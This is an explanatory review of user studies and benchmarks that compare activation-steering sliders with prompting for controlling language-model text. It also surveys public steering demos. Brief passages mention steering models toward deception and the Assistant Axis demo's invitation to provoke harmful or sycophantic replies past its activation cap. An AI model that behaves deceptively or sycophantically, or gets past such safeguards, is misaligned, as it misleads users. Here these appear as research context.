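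To check that the sliders worked, pathologists rated how much of a feature the results contained, without knowing which results came from a slider. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. But pushing "fused glands" to the maximum sometimes brought up harmless tissue with a similar dotted look. In early versions, moving the slider the other way could return pictures with no glands, when users had expected separate ones.

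Twelve pathologists then judged six difficult prostate images each, three with the tool and three with an ordinary list of search results. They rated the tool's examples as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and the work as slightly less effort (2.8 against 3.3), and all 12 preferred the tool. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with the tool (p = .55), although Cai and colleagues point out that only a full clinical trial could detect a subtle difference. The tool also let people crop the picture or pick out good examples, so we can't tell how much the sliders contributed. The ordinary list gave people no comparable way to refine a search, which makes it a weaker baseline than prompting.

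### A chatbot that plans activities

*Steerable Chatbots*, by Bo and colleagues, did use prompting as its baseline. Its steering vectors ran between opposite preferences, such as budget and luxury. When asked where to have dinner, a chatbot steered fully towards luxury might suggest a Michelin-starred restaurant, while one steered fully towards budget might suggest a cheap chain.

Fourteen people planned activities with four versions of the chatbot. In one, they set the steering strength with a slider. Another set the strength through a calibration step, based on their choices between alternatives. A third was designed to learn their preferences automatically, and the fourth offered only prompting. The researchers then measured the correlation between the preferences people had stated and those reflected in the chatbot's answers. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent confidence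 interval for each correlation, calculated as if it came from 14 independent observations, one per person.

| Version | Correlation (r) | Variation accounted for (r²) | Interval with 14 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 | 21% | −0.09 to 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 35% | 0.09 to 0.85 |
| Automatic learner | 0.26 | 7% | −0.31 to 0.69 |
| Prompting alone | 0.11 | 1% | −0.45 to 0.61 |

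Steering looks much better than prompting on these figures, especially after calibration. But people's ratings of their satisfaction, sense of control and likelihood of use did not differ significantly between the versions.

The correlations partly reflect how each version receives the user's preferences. If someone says she wants a cheap evening and moves the slider to "budget", that setting goes straight into the tool, and she will get cheap suggestions as long as the steering vector works. So a high correlation is good evidence that the vectors work and that people set them sensibly. With prompting, the chatbot receives the preference only if the user types it. People may have typed their preferences and got answers that didn't reflect them, or they may not have mentioned them. If they didn't mention them, a reminder to include the budget might have closed much of the gap.

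A correlation also doesn't show whether the answers were at the right level, so answers could follow people's preferences without satisfying them. Suppose three people want to spend $20, $50 and $80 on dinner, and the chatbot suggests places that cost $120, $150 and $180. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every suggestion costs $100 more than the person wants to spend.

### How much data did 14 people provide?

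The correlations pool several turns of conversation per person, and turns from the same person are not independent. A person who wants luxury probably wants it in every turn, and a steering setting that suits one of her questions will often suit the next. Treating each turn as a new observation therefore makes the results look more precise than they are. A common correction is

effective sample = number of turns ÷ (1 + (turns per person − 1) × similarity)

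where similarity runs from 0, if a person's turns are no more alike than anyone else's, to 1, if they are interchangeable. Suppose each person contributed five turns to each version, making 70, with a similarity of 0.5. The effective sample would be 70 ÷ 3, or about 23. The slider's correlation of 0.46 would then have an interval of about 0.06 to 0.73, which just excludes zero. With a similarity of 1, the effective sample is 14 and the interval includes zero.

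The comparison with prompting depends even more on whether the turns are independent. If all 70 were, the difference between 0.46 and 0.11 would be statistically significant (p ≈ .03). With only 14 observations per version, it would be far from significant (p ≈ .36), as would the larger difference between calibration and prompting (p ≈ .18). These calculations are rough because they ignore the fact that the same people used every version, and an analysis that accounted for this could be more sensitive. A better approach would be to calculate how far each answer was from the person's preferences, average these distances for each person in each version, and compare the averages between versions.

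The results for satisfaction are also inconclusive. With 14 people each trying every version, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so this one could have missed a moderate increase in satisfaction from steering. But steering may also not have increased satisfaction. People may care less about how closely a suggestion matches their stated preferences than about whether it sounds fun. Steering can also make text less coherent, which could cancel out the benefit of a better match.

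### Why a favourite should not face the average

Comparing each person's favourite of three steered versions with a single prompting baseline favours steering, even if all four versions are equally good. The comparison does account for differences in how people like to control a chatbot, which an average over the three steered versions would hide. For example, someone who hates sliders may love the automatic learner.

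Ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the version, such as an easier topic or a lucky first answer. Suppose someone has no real preference and gives each version a 4, 5 or 6 at random. The average rating is 5, but the average of the highest of three ratings is

(1 × 4 + 7 × 5 + 19 × 6) ÷ 27 = 5.67

because, of the 27 possible combinations of three ratings, one has a maximum of 4, seven have a maximum of 5 and 19 have a maximum of 6. The favourite would beat the baseline by two-thirds of a point through luck alone. With ratings that follow a bell curve, the highest of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. By coincidence, that is about the size of difference that a study of 14 people can reliably detect, so this comparison could produce a significant result from pure noise.

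The bias is smaller if people have strong, stable preferences, because luck then has less effect on which version they choose. Asking people to choose their favourite out of all four versions doesn't remove it, since three-quarters of them would pick a steered one by chance. Researchers could avoid the problem by having people choose a favourite steered version in one session, then rate that version and prompting afresh in a second. They could also give people three versions of the prompting interface and compare each person's favourite with their favourite steered version.

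### Sliders for differences between a model's own drafts

Bo and colleagues chose in advance which preferences their sliders would cover. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead bases its sliders on variation in the model's own answers. If a model answers the same request many times, some answers are more formal or vivid than others. DimSteer looks for the main differences and turns them into sliders for that request.

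It works in four steps:

1. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, writes 30 drafts in response to the user's request. For each draft, the tool records the activations at layer 21 and averages them over all the tokens, which gives one list of numbers per draft.
2. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these 30 lists differ most, then up to two more directions at right angles to it. If activations had only two numbers and three drafts were at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 2), the first direction would be (2, 1), because the drafts differ only along that line.
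3. Another model, Llama 3 8B, reads three drafts from each end of a direction and gives the difference a short label, such as "Formality".
4. When the user moves a slider, the tool rewrites the draft while adding that direction to the activations at layer 21.

The formula for the last step is

h' = h + ‖h‖ × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

where h is the activation, ‖h‖ its length, and each v a direction of length 1. Each α is the setting of one slider, from −1.5 to 1.5. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a length of 5. If one slider has the direction (1, 0) and is set to 0.5, the tool adds (2.5, 0) and the model continues with (5.5, 4). At the maximum setting, the tool adds a vector one and a half times as long as the activation itself. That is three times the largest push in the study that steered prose from calm to storm, although the two used different models and layers. Mallavarapu and Gu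 chose the limits by reading trial outputs and checking that they were still fluent and on topic.

The method can only create sliders for differences that already appear among the model's drafts. If none of the 30 drafts is ironic, there will be no slider for irony. But users can type in a missing trait, and the tool builds a steering vector for it from contrasting examples.

Mallavarapu and Gu summarise an earlier test that gives some reason to think the sliders are relevant. Eight people looked at 20 requests and listed 245 sliders they wanted. About 73 per cent of the directions the method found matched a slider on the list, and these covered about 44 per cent of the list. For an equivalent analysis that used the text but not the activations, the figures were 38 and 21 per cent.

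### Sixteen people revise drafts

In the main trial, 16 people revised five short texts with each interface. Four were the same for everyone: descriptions of a night market and a thunderstorm, a message celebrating a product launch, and an urgent request for help with a software crash. Each participant chose the fifth. They typed instructions in one interface and used one to three sliders in the other, which the researchers told them to rely on instead of typing requests. Half the participants started with prompting and half with sliders. Both interfaces ran the same model and could highlight what had changed since the first draft.

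| Measure | Prompting | Sliders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, median (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 | < .001 |
| Effort, median (1 to 7) | 6 | 2 | < .001 |
| Frustration, median (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 | < .001 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.72 | 3.22 | Not tested |
| Revisions per task, median | 3.5 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| Perceived success, median (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 | .513 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind", median (1 to 7) | 5 | 6 | .480 |

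Every participant found the sliders less mentally demanding than prompting, and each was faster with them on average. The difference in effort is more impressive because all of them had written prompts before and 13 used AI for writing every day, so practice should have favoured prompting. It's also plausible, since moving one of three sliders takes less thought than deciding what is wrong with a text and describing it.

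However, people did not clearly prefer the sliders. Of the 16 participants, 11 chose them overall (p = .21), nine felt more in control with them, and eight would rather use them for their own writing. The overall result is compatible with anywhere from 41 to 89 per cent of such users preferring sliders. For the result to be significant, at least 13 participants would have had to choose them. Even if three-quarters of all such users preferred sliders, a trial of this size would reach that threshold only about 40 per cent of the time.

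Those who preferred prompting liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several people wanted to use both sliders and prompts. The complete tool allows this, but the trial compared sliders alone with prompting alone. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the sliders, though it doesn't show how well people would do with both.

### What the saved time may mean

Based on the medians, each revision took roughly 98 seconds with prompting and 43 seconds with sliders. The system took an average of 15 seconds to process a slider change, so people spent perhaps half a minute deciding on each change and reading the result. Mallavarapu and Gu conclude that each revision took less effort with sliders. That fits the data, but people may also have finished sooner because they had fewer options. With only three sliders, they could soon try them all and settle for the best result,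 instead of thinking of yet another request to type.

The times also varied surprisingly little. Tasks took between 5.3 and 6.2 minutes with prompting and between 3.0 and 3.5 minutes with sliders. People could continue until they were satisfied, so we would expect fussy writers to take much longer than easy-going ones. Something else, such as the pace of a supervised session, may have influenced when people stopped. If so, the time sliders save could be quite different when people write on their own.

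The result may also depend on the model. Qwen3.5-4B has about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots. A small model may make the wrong change or change more than the user wanted, so the user has to ask again. People might need fewer revisions with a more capable model, which would make prompting a stronger baseline. Steering could improve too, so the trial can't show whether the result would change.

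### Nobody judged the texts

The trial's only evidence about results is people's ratings of their own success. These ratings did not differ significantly between sliders and prompting, but a trial with only 16 people could miss a moderate difference in either direction.

People may also have judged success by different standards with each tool. Suppose someone wants the launch message to thank the design team by name. With prompting, she can ask for that and check whether it happened. None of the sliders can do it, so she might make the message more enthusiastic instead and judge her success by that. She could give both versions a 6, even though only one contains what she originally wanted.

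Before using either interface on a text, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they intended to change. Independent readers could judge how well each final draft matched these intentions, without knowing which interface had produced it. They could also judge which of a person's two drafts was better written and whether the facts had stayed the same. Mallavarapu and Gu recommend blind ratings of quality and content for future studies.

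Such ratings matter because the sliders sometimes changed more than their labels described. When asked whether the sliders changed only what the labels described, participants gave a median answer of 4.5 out of 7, which was not significantly above the neutral midpoint. Thirteen of them used the highlighted changes to check what a slider had done, but a writer who has looked at several versions of a message may still overlook an awkward phrase that a new reader would notice.

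### Recognising a change and having to name it

The best argument for steering sliders is that people may not know what to ask for. Interface designers distinguish between recall, in which a user has to think of a command, and recognition, in which the user picks it from what is on the screen. Prompting depends on recall. A writer may feel that a message to colleagues is wrong, but to fix it with a prompt she has to work out that it's too chatty and say so. With a slider called "Directness", she only has to recognise what she wants.

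Participants' answers seem to strongly support this. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they had wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted the storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable but "couldn't think of how to describe it", and was glad to find a slider called "Dissonance".

But other comments came from participants who had already named the change they wanted. One wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised this in the "Formality" slider. Another wanted a message to be more "straight to the point" and chose "Directness". The sliders gave these participants a tidier label for an idea they already had, and a chatbot could have acted on their original words.

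A smaller follow-up casts some doubt on the 15 of 16 result. Eight new people read lists of slider labels for the four shared texts and marked the ones they would have thought of themselves. They marked the automatically discovered labels 52 per cent of the time. They may have overestimated, because an idea often seems obvious once somebody has suggested it. But the original participants answered a single question about all the changes together, so someone who would have thought of two sliders out of three could still have disagreed. In the earlier test, people who had seen no sliders also asked for most of the kinds of change that the method found. That test pooled about 12 requests for each text, though, so it shows only that at least one person thought of each of those changes.

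The participants' written intentions would provide a better measure than any of these memories or guesses. A reader who didn't know the study's purpose could count how many slider labels matched something each person had written before seeing them. Even a low count wouldn't show whether the sliders revealed wishes people already had or created new ones. Mallavarapu and Gu cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often construct preferences from the options in front of them, so someone might want more sensory detail only because they saw a slider called "Sensory". To find out how easily this happens, researchers could show some people labels discovered for a different text. If people said they had wanted those changes too, their agreement would be weak evidence that the real sliders met an existing need.

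### Suggestions on one side only

The slider interface also suggested what to change, while the prompting interface suggested nothing. For the launch message, the slider interface displayed "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Tone", and people could see short examples of text from each end of the scale. If the prompting interface had shown the same words beside its text box, people might have prompted with much less effort.

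The order of the sessions may have reduced this imbalance a little. Everyone revised the same texts with both interfaces, so the eight people who began with sliders already knew the labels when they wrote prompts. If this made prompting easier for them, the trial slightly understated the sliders' advantage. The people who used the sliders second had already spent time improving the same texts, which gave them an advantage when they used the sliders. Comparing only the first sessions would avoid both effects, but would leave only eight people in each group.

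The follow-up also tested whether an ordinary chatbot could supply suggestions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, proposed three labels for each of the four texts. The eight new people judged both sets of suggestions without knowing where they came from, and the table shows the results.

| Judgement | Discovered from activations | Suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather have this set of three | 21 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
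| Label is useful | 81% | 84% |
| Would have thought of it unaided | 52% | 68% |
| Useful and would not have thought of it | 29% | 17% |

People found individual discovered labels and chatbot labels useful about equally often. The discovered labels were less predictable, which helps if the aim is to suggest new ideas, and people chose them more often as a set. But the 32 choices came from only eight people. Five mostly chose the discovered labels, one mostly chose the chatbot's, and two were evenly divided, so the difference could easily be chance. They also saw only a list of labels and never found out whether a slider with a given label worked. Mallavarapu and Gu describe the comparison as exploratory and acknowledge that their main trial can't separate the benefit of discovering the controls from that of having sliders. Other researchers have made it possible to separate the two by building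 sliders that rewrite the prompt without changing activations.

### Can readers tell that a text has been steered?

Neither trial included outside readers' opinions of the texts, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. Readers rated how strongly each text expressed the emotion and how easy it was to understand.

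A steering strength of about 0.15 reliably made the emotion stronger while keeping the text comprehensible. This number isn't comparable with DimSteer's settings, because the researchers scaled their vectors differently and applied them at every layer. The effect varied greatly between emotions, so someone with six identical sliders would find that some worked well and one did almost nothing. After setting aside other systematic differences, steering strength accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation in ratings for disgust and 54 for fear, but only 4 for surprise.

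The researchers built the vector for surprise from 5,839 labelled comments, compared with 881 for disgust and 814 for fear, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain its weak result. Surprise may be harder to express as a tone, because something surprising usually has to happen in the text.

These ratings are better evidence that steering can produce a change people notice than a writer's own opinion would be. But the researchers chose the steering strengths, and nobody used a slider to reach a goal. Diallo and colleagues argue that prompting lacks the graded control that a steering strength provides, but their experiment compared steering strengths only with one another, so it doesn't test that claim. A person can also ask a chatbot for a little more fear or a lot more, and the same readers could have rated the resulting texts.

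Other work on steering interfaces has focused on making them easy to use. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes a display that lets lay people strengthen or weaken features in Llama 3.1 8B, through a service from the interpretability company Goodfire. In its user tests, the most valuable use for lay people was creating a persona for a particular purpose. The tests also helped the designers decide how to present the features. People can also create a persona by writing a system prompt, so a fair trial would have one group create a character by steering and another create the same character by prompting, then have strangers chat with the results.

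## Is it access to internals that helps, or the slider?

A steering slider differs from a chat window in two ways. The user drags a control instead of typing, and the tool changes activations instead of adding words to the prompt. If people do better with the slider, either difference could be the reason. The distinction matters because a slider that only rewrites the prompt would work with any chatbot, including those whose developers keep the weights private.

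### Two changes at once

In the DimSteer trial, people took an average of 5.72 minutes per task with typed prompts and 3.22 with sliders that changed activations. The saving of 2.5 minutes has two parts:

time saved = (typed prompts − prompt slider) + (prompt slider − activation slider)

The trial didn't test a "prompt slider", which would look the same to the user but turn each setting into words and add them to the prompt. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the time saved came from the slider itself and how much came from the activations. If people had needed 3.4 minutes with a prompt slider, the slider itself would account for 2.32 minutes of the saving and the activations for 0.18. If they had needed 5.5 minutes, nearly all of the saving would be due to the activations.

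Other controls don't change the model's activations. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) lets people select or drag parts of a text or picture and converts these actions into prompts. *PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2026) puts instructions on movable cards, and *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses menus of options. The table sorts these studies and the two steering trials by the control people used and what it changed.

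| | Changes the prompt | Changes activations |
|---|---|---|
| Text box | Ordinary chat | Steerable Chatbots (automatic version) |
| Slider or other control | Masson and colleagues; Amin and colleagues; Drosos and colleagues | Steerable Chatbots (slider version); DimSteer |

The automatic version of Steerable Chatbots only roughly fits its cell. It is there because the chatbot was meant to learn people's preferences without them setting a steering strength.

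Both steering trials compared sliders that change activations with ordinary chat, so the interface and the mechanism differed at the same time. To isolate the effect of changing activations, a trial would have to compare a slider that does this with one that doesn't (the bottom row of the table), keeping the labels, model and waiting time the same. None of these studies did that. Such a trial might also need far more people than the existing ones. If each person tried both sliders and the mechanism made a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, reliably detecting it would take about 200 people.

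### Sliders that leave activations alone

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-person test of Malleable Prompting, the closest thing to the missing slider. Users highlight a phrase in their own prompt, such as "funny", and turn it into a control. Menus and number buttons rewrite the prompt, but sliders change the model's probabilities for the next token, so the sliders belong in neither column of the table.

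For each token, the model computes the probabilities twice, with "funny" in the prompt and without it. The tool then combines them:

new probability ∝ p(without) × (p(with) / p(without))^λ

where λ is the slider's setting, from 0 to 3. Suppose "ridiculous" has a probability of 1 per cent without "funny" and 2 per cent with it. At settings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent, before the tool rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100. A setting of 1 has the same effect as leaving "funny" in the prompt, and higher settings exaggerate it. The tool needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide, but it never reads or changes an activation.

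Participants used both Malleable Prompting and ordinary chat, with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. With each interface, they tried to reproduce three versions of an email or an explanation. Each version was defined by four preferences, such as tone and audience. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced a text judged whether it met each preference. On average, texts met 3.61 of the four preferences with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat (p = .036). If everyone finished all three versions, that is about 130 of 144 preferences met with Malleable Prompting and 119 with chat.

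This is better evidence about the quality of the results than either steering trial provides, because someone other than the user judged the texts. But the gain is small, and the significance test seems to have counted each text as an independent observation, although each person wrote three per interface. The targets suited the tool, since the researchers defined them with the same categories of preference they had used to design the controls. The tool also suggested preferences, highlighted the words each control had influenced, and kept a map of earlier drafts, any of which could have helped. Still, people used sliders more than any other control, for 659 of 769 adjustments.

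### Speed, effort and a sense of control

DimSteer's clearest benefits were speed and lower effort, and people have also gained both from tools that only write prompts. Twelve people edited prose, code and simple pictures with one such tool, DirectGPT, and with a copy of ChatGPT that used the same model. Tasks took an average of 56 seconds with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the copy. The real gap is probably wider, because 35 per cent of tasks with the copy ended at the three-minute limit, compared with 8 per cent with DirectGPT. People also rated their DirectGPT results as closer to the target, at 4.84 out of 5 compared with 3.89, although the difference for code was only 0.10 and not significant.

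DirectGPT has no sliders. Three-quarters of the tasks in its study involved changing particular parts of something, which is easier to do by pointing than by describing. The tool has the model rewrite only the selected passage and puts the result back in place, so the rest of the text can't change. The study used GPT-3.5, and current models more reliably follow instructions to change only one part, so the advantage over chat may have shrunk.

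PromptCanvas is closer to a set of sliders. A card might be titled "Tone" and have the value "hopeful", and the tool adds both to a request to rephrase the text. In one laboratory study, 18 people gave it an average of 82 out of 100 on a questionnaire about support for creativity, compared with 62 for a chat interface. In another, 18 new people gave it 83, compared with 56 for Wordcraft, an existing AI writing tool. They also felt more in control of the outcome with PromptCanvas (5.94 against 4.28 out of 7) and reported a lower mental load. Ten people from the first study then used it for two weeks and rated it at 80, but that study had no comparison.

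People can feel in control of a model without access to its internals. With Malleable Prompting, they rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for chat, a clearer gain than either steering trial found. This doesn't show that prompt-based controls are better, because the tasks and models differed, and people may be generous to an interface that the researchers obviously invented.

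Controls can be tailored to a user's request without access to the model's internals. In Dynamic Prompt Middleware, a language model reads the user's question and writes suitable options. For a question about a spreadsheet formula, it might offer a choice between learning to apply the formula and learning to fix it. Sixteen people tried both these options and a fixed set, and rated the tailored ones more effective for controlling the answers (6.44 against 5.81 out of 7, p = .02) but slightly more work to use. Drosos and colleagues deliberately left out a plain chat condition, so we can't tell from this study whether either set was better than typing.

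### Steering against prompting without users

If the mechanism matters to users, it should change the text the model writes. Researchers have often compared steering with prompting by having one language model write answers and another grade them.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a common test. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe its scoring. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the chosen concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

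score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but only partly follows the instruction scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a steered model that talks about cake when the user asked for a train timetable scores zero. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) cites AxBench among the evidence that activation steering has struggled to outperform prompting.

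The result depends on what the user wants to change. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two methods on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts only told the model who to be. The table gives the judge's average ratings of how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, out of 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
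| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting on personality and much worse on public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts and vocabulary that a role requires. A prompt containing the name "Marie Curie" lets the model use what it learned about her in training. If this explanation is right, it should reassure designers of style sliders, whose labels are mostly tendencies such as formality or enthusiasm.

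However, the ratings in the table don't measure damage to the rest of the answer. Steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted ones scored around 80 and 88. The steered averages may include strengths that no designer would offer, since they cover settings from 1 to 20 and quality fell steadily as the setting rose. Even so, a user who wants a more outgoing email is unlikely to accept one that is no longer about the right topic.

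Steering went much further than prompting on one trait, hallucination (making things up), where its rating was more than 60 points above the prompted model's. Changing activations can evidently produce some behaviour that a simple instruction doesn't. Few users would want a slider for hallucination, but the result is a reason not to assume that steering and prompting are interchangeable.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

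Steering may work less well than prompting because of how tools usually apply it. A prompt also works by changing activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte measured these changes. They took a reply that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran it through the model again without the instruction. They then subtracted the new activations from the original ones to find what the instruction contributed at each token.

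The contribution was large at some tokens and almost nothing at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token, including those that a prompt would have left alone. So the researchers let the strength vary:

h' = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

As before, h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the overall strength. The weights w and constant b work like a probe that measures how much steering each token needs. If w·h + b is −1, the tool adds nothing at that token. If it is 2, the tool adds 2αv. The researchers trained the weights on replies to prompts, either to reproduce the changes the prompt makes to the activations or to make the same reply more likely.

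This method did better than earlier forms of steering, especially among coherent answers, and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas, though no users took part in these comparisons. The results weaken the argument that prompting will always produce better text. But they give users a reason to prefer steering only if the method offers something beyond the prompt it learned from. It might offer a better scale. During training, α was the judge's rating of how strongly each reply showed the trait, so the setting should correspond to an amount that a reader would notice.

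### A slider that does nothing

People may also like a control that has no effect. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that settings for choosing what to see first in a social media feed raised people's satisfaction even when the settings didn't affect the feed.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, found a much smaller effect than the original study. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a set of 17 experiments with 10,825 people, found that having a choice, for example between equally good lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. But choosing a ticket isn't much like adjusting a text and reading the result, so researchers would have to measure the effect in a steering trial.

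People's expectations may also affect their ratings of effort, which provided DimSteer's strongest results. In *The Illusion of Performance*, Bosch, Welsch and colleagues (2024) gave people false information about a screen's refresh rate. People continued to believe what they had been told, but their measured performance was the same at both supposed rates. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which an interface that gave no real support made people think they were performing better and rate their workload lower.

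In a steering trial, a dummy slider would redraft the text whenever the user moved it, but with the steering strength fixed at zero. Each draft would still differ by chance, and the user might well believe that the slider had caused the difference. Comparing it with a real slider would separate several explanations:

- If people rated both sliders equally highly, the ratings would be no evidence that steering had helped.
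- If the dummy was also as quick and easy as the real slider, the savings in time and effort would come from having a simple control.
- If independent readers found that the real slider's texts matched people's written intentions better, steering would have improved the result, whatever the users thought.

A dummy slider can also lead to text that is actually better. Someone who moves it four times has five drafts to choose from. If draft quality varies randomly along a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical draft. A user who can recognise the best draft and go back to it gains from the repeated attempts alone. A prompting group with a "try again" button would have the same advantage, and a real slider should do better than both the dummy slider and the button.

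### What internals could still add

One argument for steering is that it allows finer adjustments than words do. Eleven of the 12 people who used Malleable Prompting described trouble conveying a degree in words. One wanted a text cut by half and got it back at a fifth of its length. Writing a number into the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate texts from 1 to 7 and found that each step up in the number raised the rating by only 0.32, compared with 0.61 for their own method.

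The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, and the researchers tried a much wider range of λ than the finished slider offers, so users may notice a smaller difference. But if the result holds, a tool can give finer control than a numbered prompt without changing activations. Bas and Novak found that under activation steering, traits grew stronger at low settings, peaked, and then weakened as the text became incoherent, so the far end of a slider could produce less of a trait than the middle.

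Researchers have tested fine gradation more than any other supposed advantage of steering. Participants used steering sliders in two trials, and readers in Diallo and colleagues' study noticed graded changes in emotion. None of these studies tested whether steering activations gives people a finer scale than a well-made prompt slider does. Some people may not want a finer scale, since several of Drosos and colleagues' participants expected sliders to be harder to use than a few distinct options because they couldn't predict what a small movement would do.

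Another argument for steering is that it persists. A vector acts on every reply until the user resets it, while a typed request may lose influence as the conversation grows. But a tool can also repeat the request automatically. Dynamic Prompt Middleware lets users pin an option, such as their preferred programming language, and adds it to the prompt for every later answer. Persistence can also be unwelcome. A humour slider left at its maximum would keep pushing the model to joke even when the user mentioned a funeral, whereas a model prompted to "be funny" can take the subject into account. None of the trials here measured whether preferences lasted better with steering. A trial could test this by having participants set a preference once and chat about other things, then asking readers to judge the final replies.

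The most distinctive thing access to internals could offer is a control for something that neither the user nor the prompt names. DimSteer comes closest, since it finds directions before it labels them. But once a slider is labeled "Directness", a user can type that word into any chatbot. The slider offers something new only if the label leaves out part of what the direction does, or if nobody would have thought of the label without looking at activations.

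Sparse autoencoders could supply thousands more directions, but a readable label is a poor predictor of how well a feature steers the model. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders and ranked them by how readable their features were, measured by how well a language model could predict them, and by how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that in any pair of autoencoders, the one with more readable features also steered better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship disappeared among the features with the greatest effect on the model's output.

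A trial could address this by leaving the labels off. One group would get a slider for a direction, with only sample texts from each end to show what it does. The other group's slider would add to the prompt a language model's description of how those samples differ. If the first group got closer to a target text, the direction would contain something useful that the description left out. None of the user studies here made that comparison.

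## What did people do with public steering demos?

The two controlled trials of steering sliders involved 14 and 16 people. Since May 2024, several companies have put steered models online, where anyone could talk to or adjust them. Far more people may have tried these demos than took part in the trials, but the companies appear to have published no usage figures. The public record consists mainly of a few shared conversations, a hackathon project and reports from users who ran into problems.

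### Demos with one fixed setting

In May 2024, Anthropic let visitors to its website chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended using $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Visitors could type whatever they liked, but they couldn't choose another feature or change how strongly this one was turned up. Anthropic took the demo down after 24 hours.

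A Hugging Face employee later imitated it with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a different landmark, the Eiffel Tower (dlouapre, *Eiffel Tower Llama*). Its public chat page, *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* on Hugging Face, was running in December 2025.

Assistant Axis, another demo with a fixed setting, is meant to make a model behave better. Anthropic built it with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) introduced it as a comparison between the ordinary Llama 70B and a capped version, in which the tool keeps activations from drifting too far from the model's usual assistant persona. Visitors can write their own messages and share the results. Chanin and colleagues invited them to try to provoke harmful or sycophantic replies from the capped version and said it was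 not unbreakable.

### Demos that let people choose

In September 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire released a chat page for Llama 3 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the page listed the features that had contributed most to a reply and let visitors turn each one up or down. Goodfire capped adjustments in either direction at the highest activation it had recorded for that feature. The page also offered a ready-made character called "Conscious Llama", which combined several features, according to Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering*.

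Ember, which Goodfire launched that December, gave programmers similar controls over two Llama models. They could choose features themselves or type a short request, such as "be funny", and let a function called Auto Steer choose the features and strengths. Goodfire had blocked features it considered harmful, which it later put at about 30 per cent of those in the smaller model and 3.5 per cent of those in the larger one.

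Neuronpedia offers the widest choice. Visitors can search for a feature by its description or upload their own steering vector, then set its strength with a slider, according to the site's guide, *Steering*. The ordinary and steered models answer the same message side by side, and visitors can share the chat through a link. The site also hosts *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's guided introduction to features in the small model Gemma 2 2B.

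Steer AI, from the expense-software company Ramp, accepts any concept a visitor types. It builds a steering vector from about 70 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence that contains the concept and one that doesn't, according to Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*. Visitors then choose a low, medium or strong setting.

| Demo | Model | What visitors could change | Availability |
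|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Claude 3 Sonnet | Only their messages | 24 hours in May 2024 |
| Eiffel Tower Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | Only their messages | Running in December 2025 |
| Assistant Axis | Llama 70B | Only their messages | Online in 2026 |
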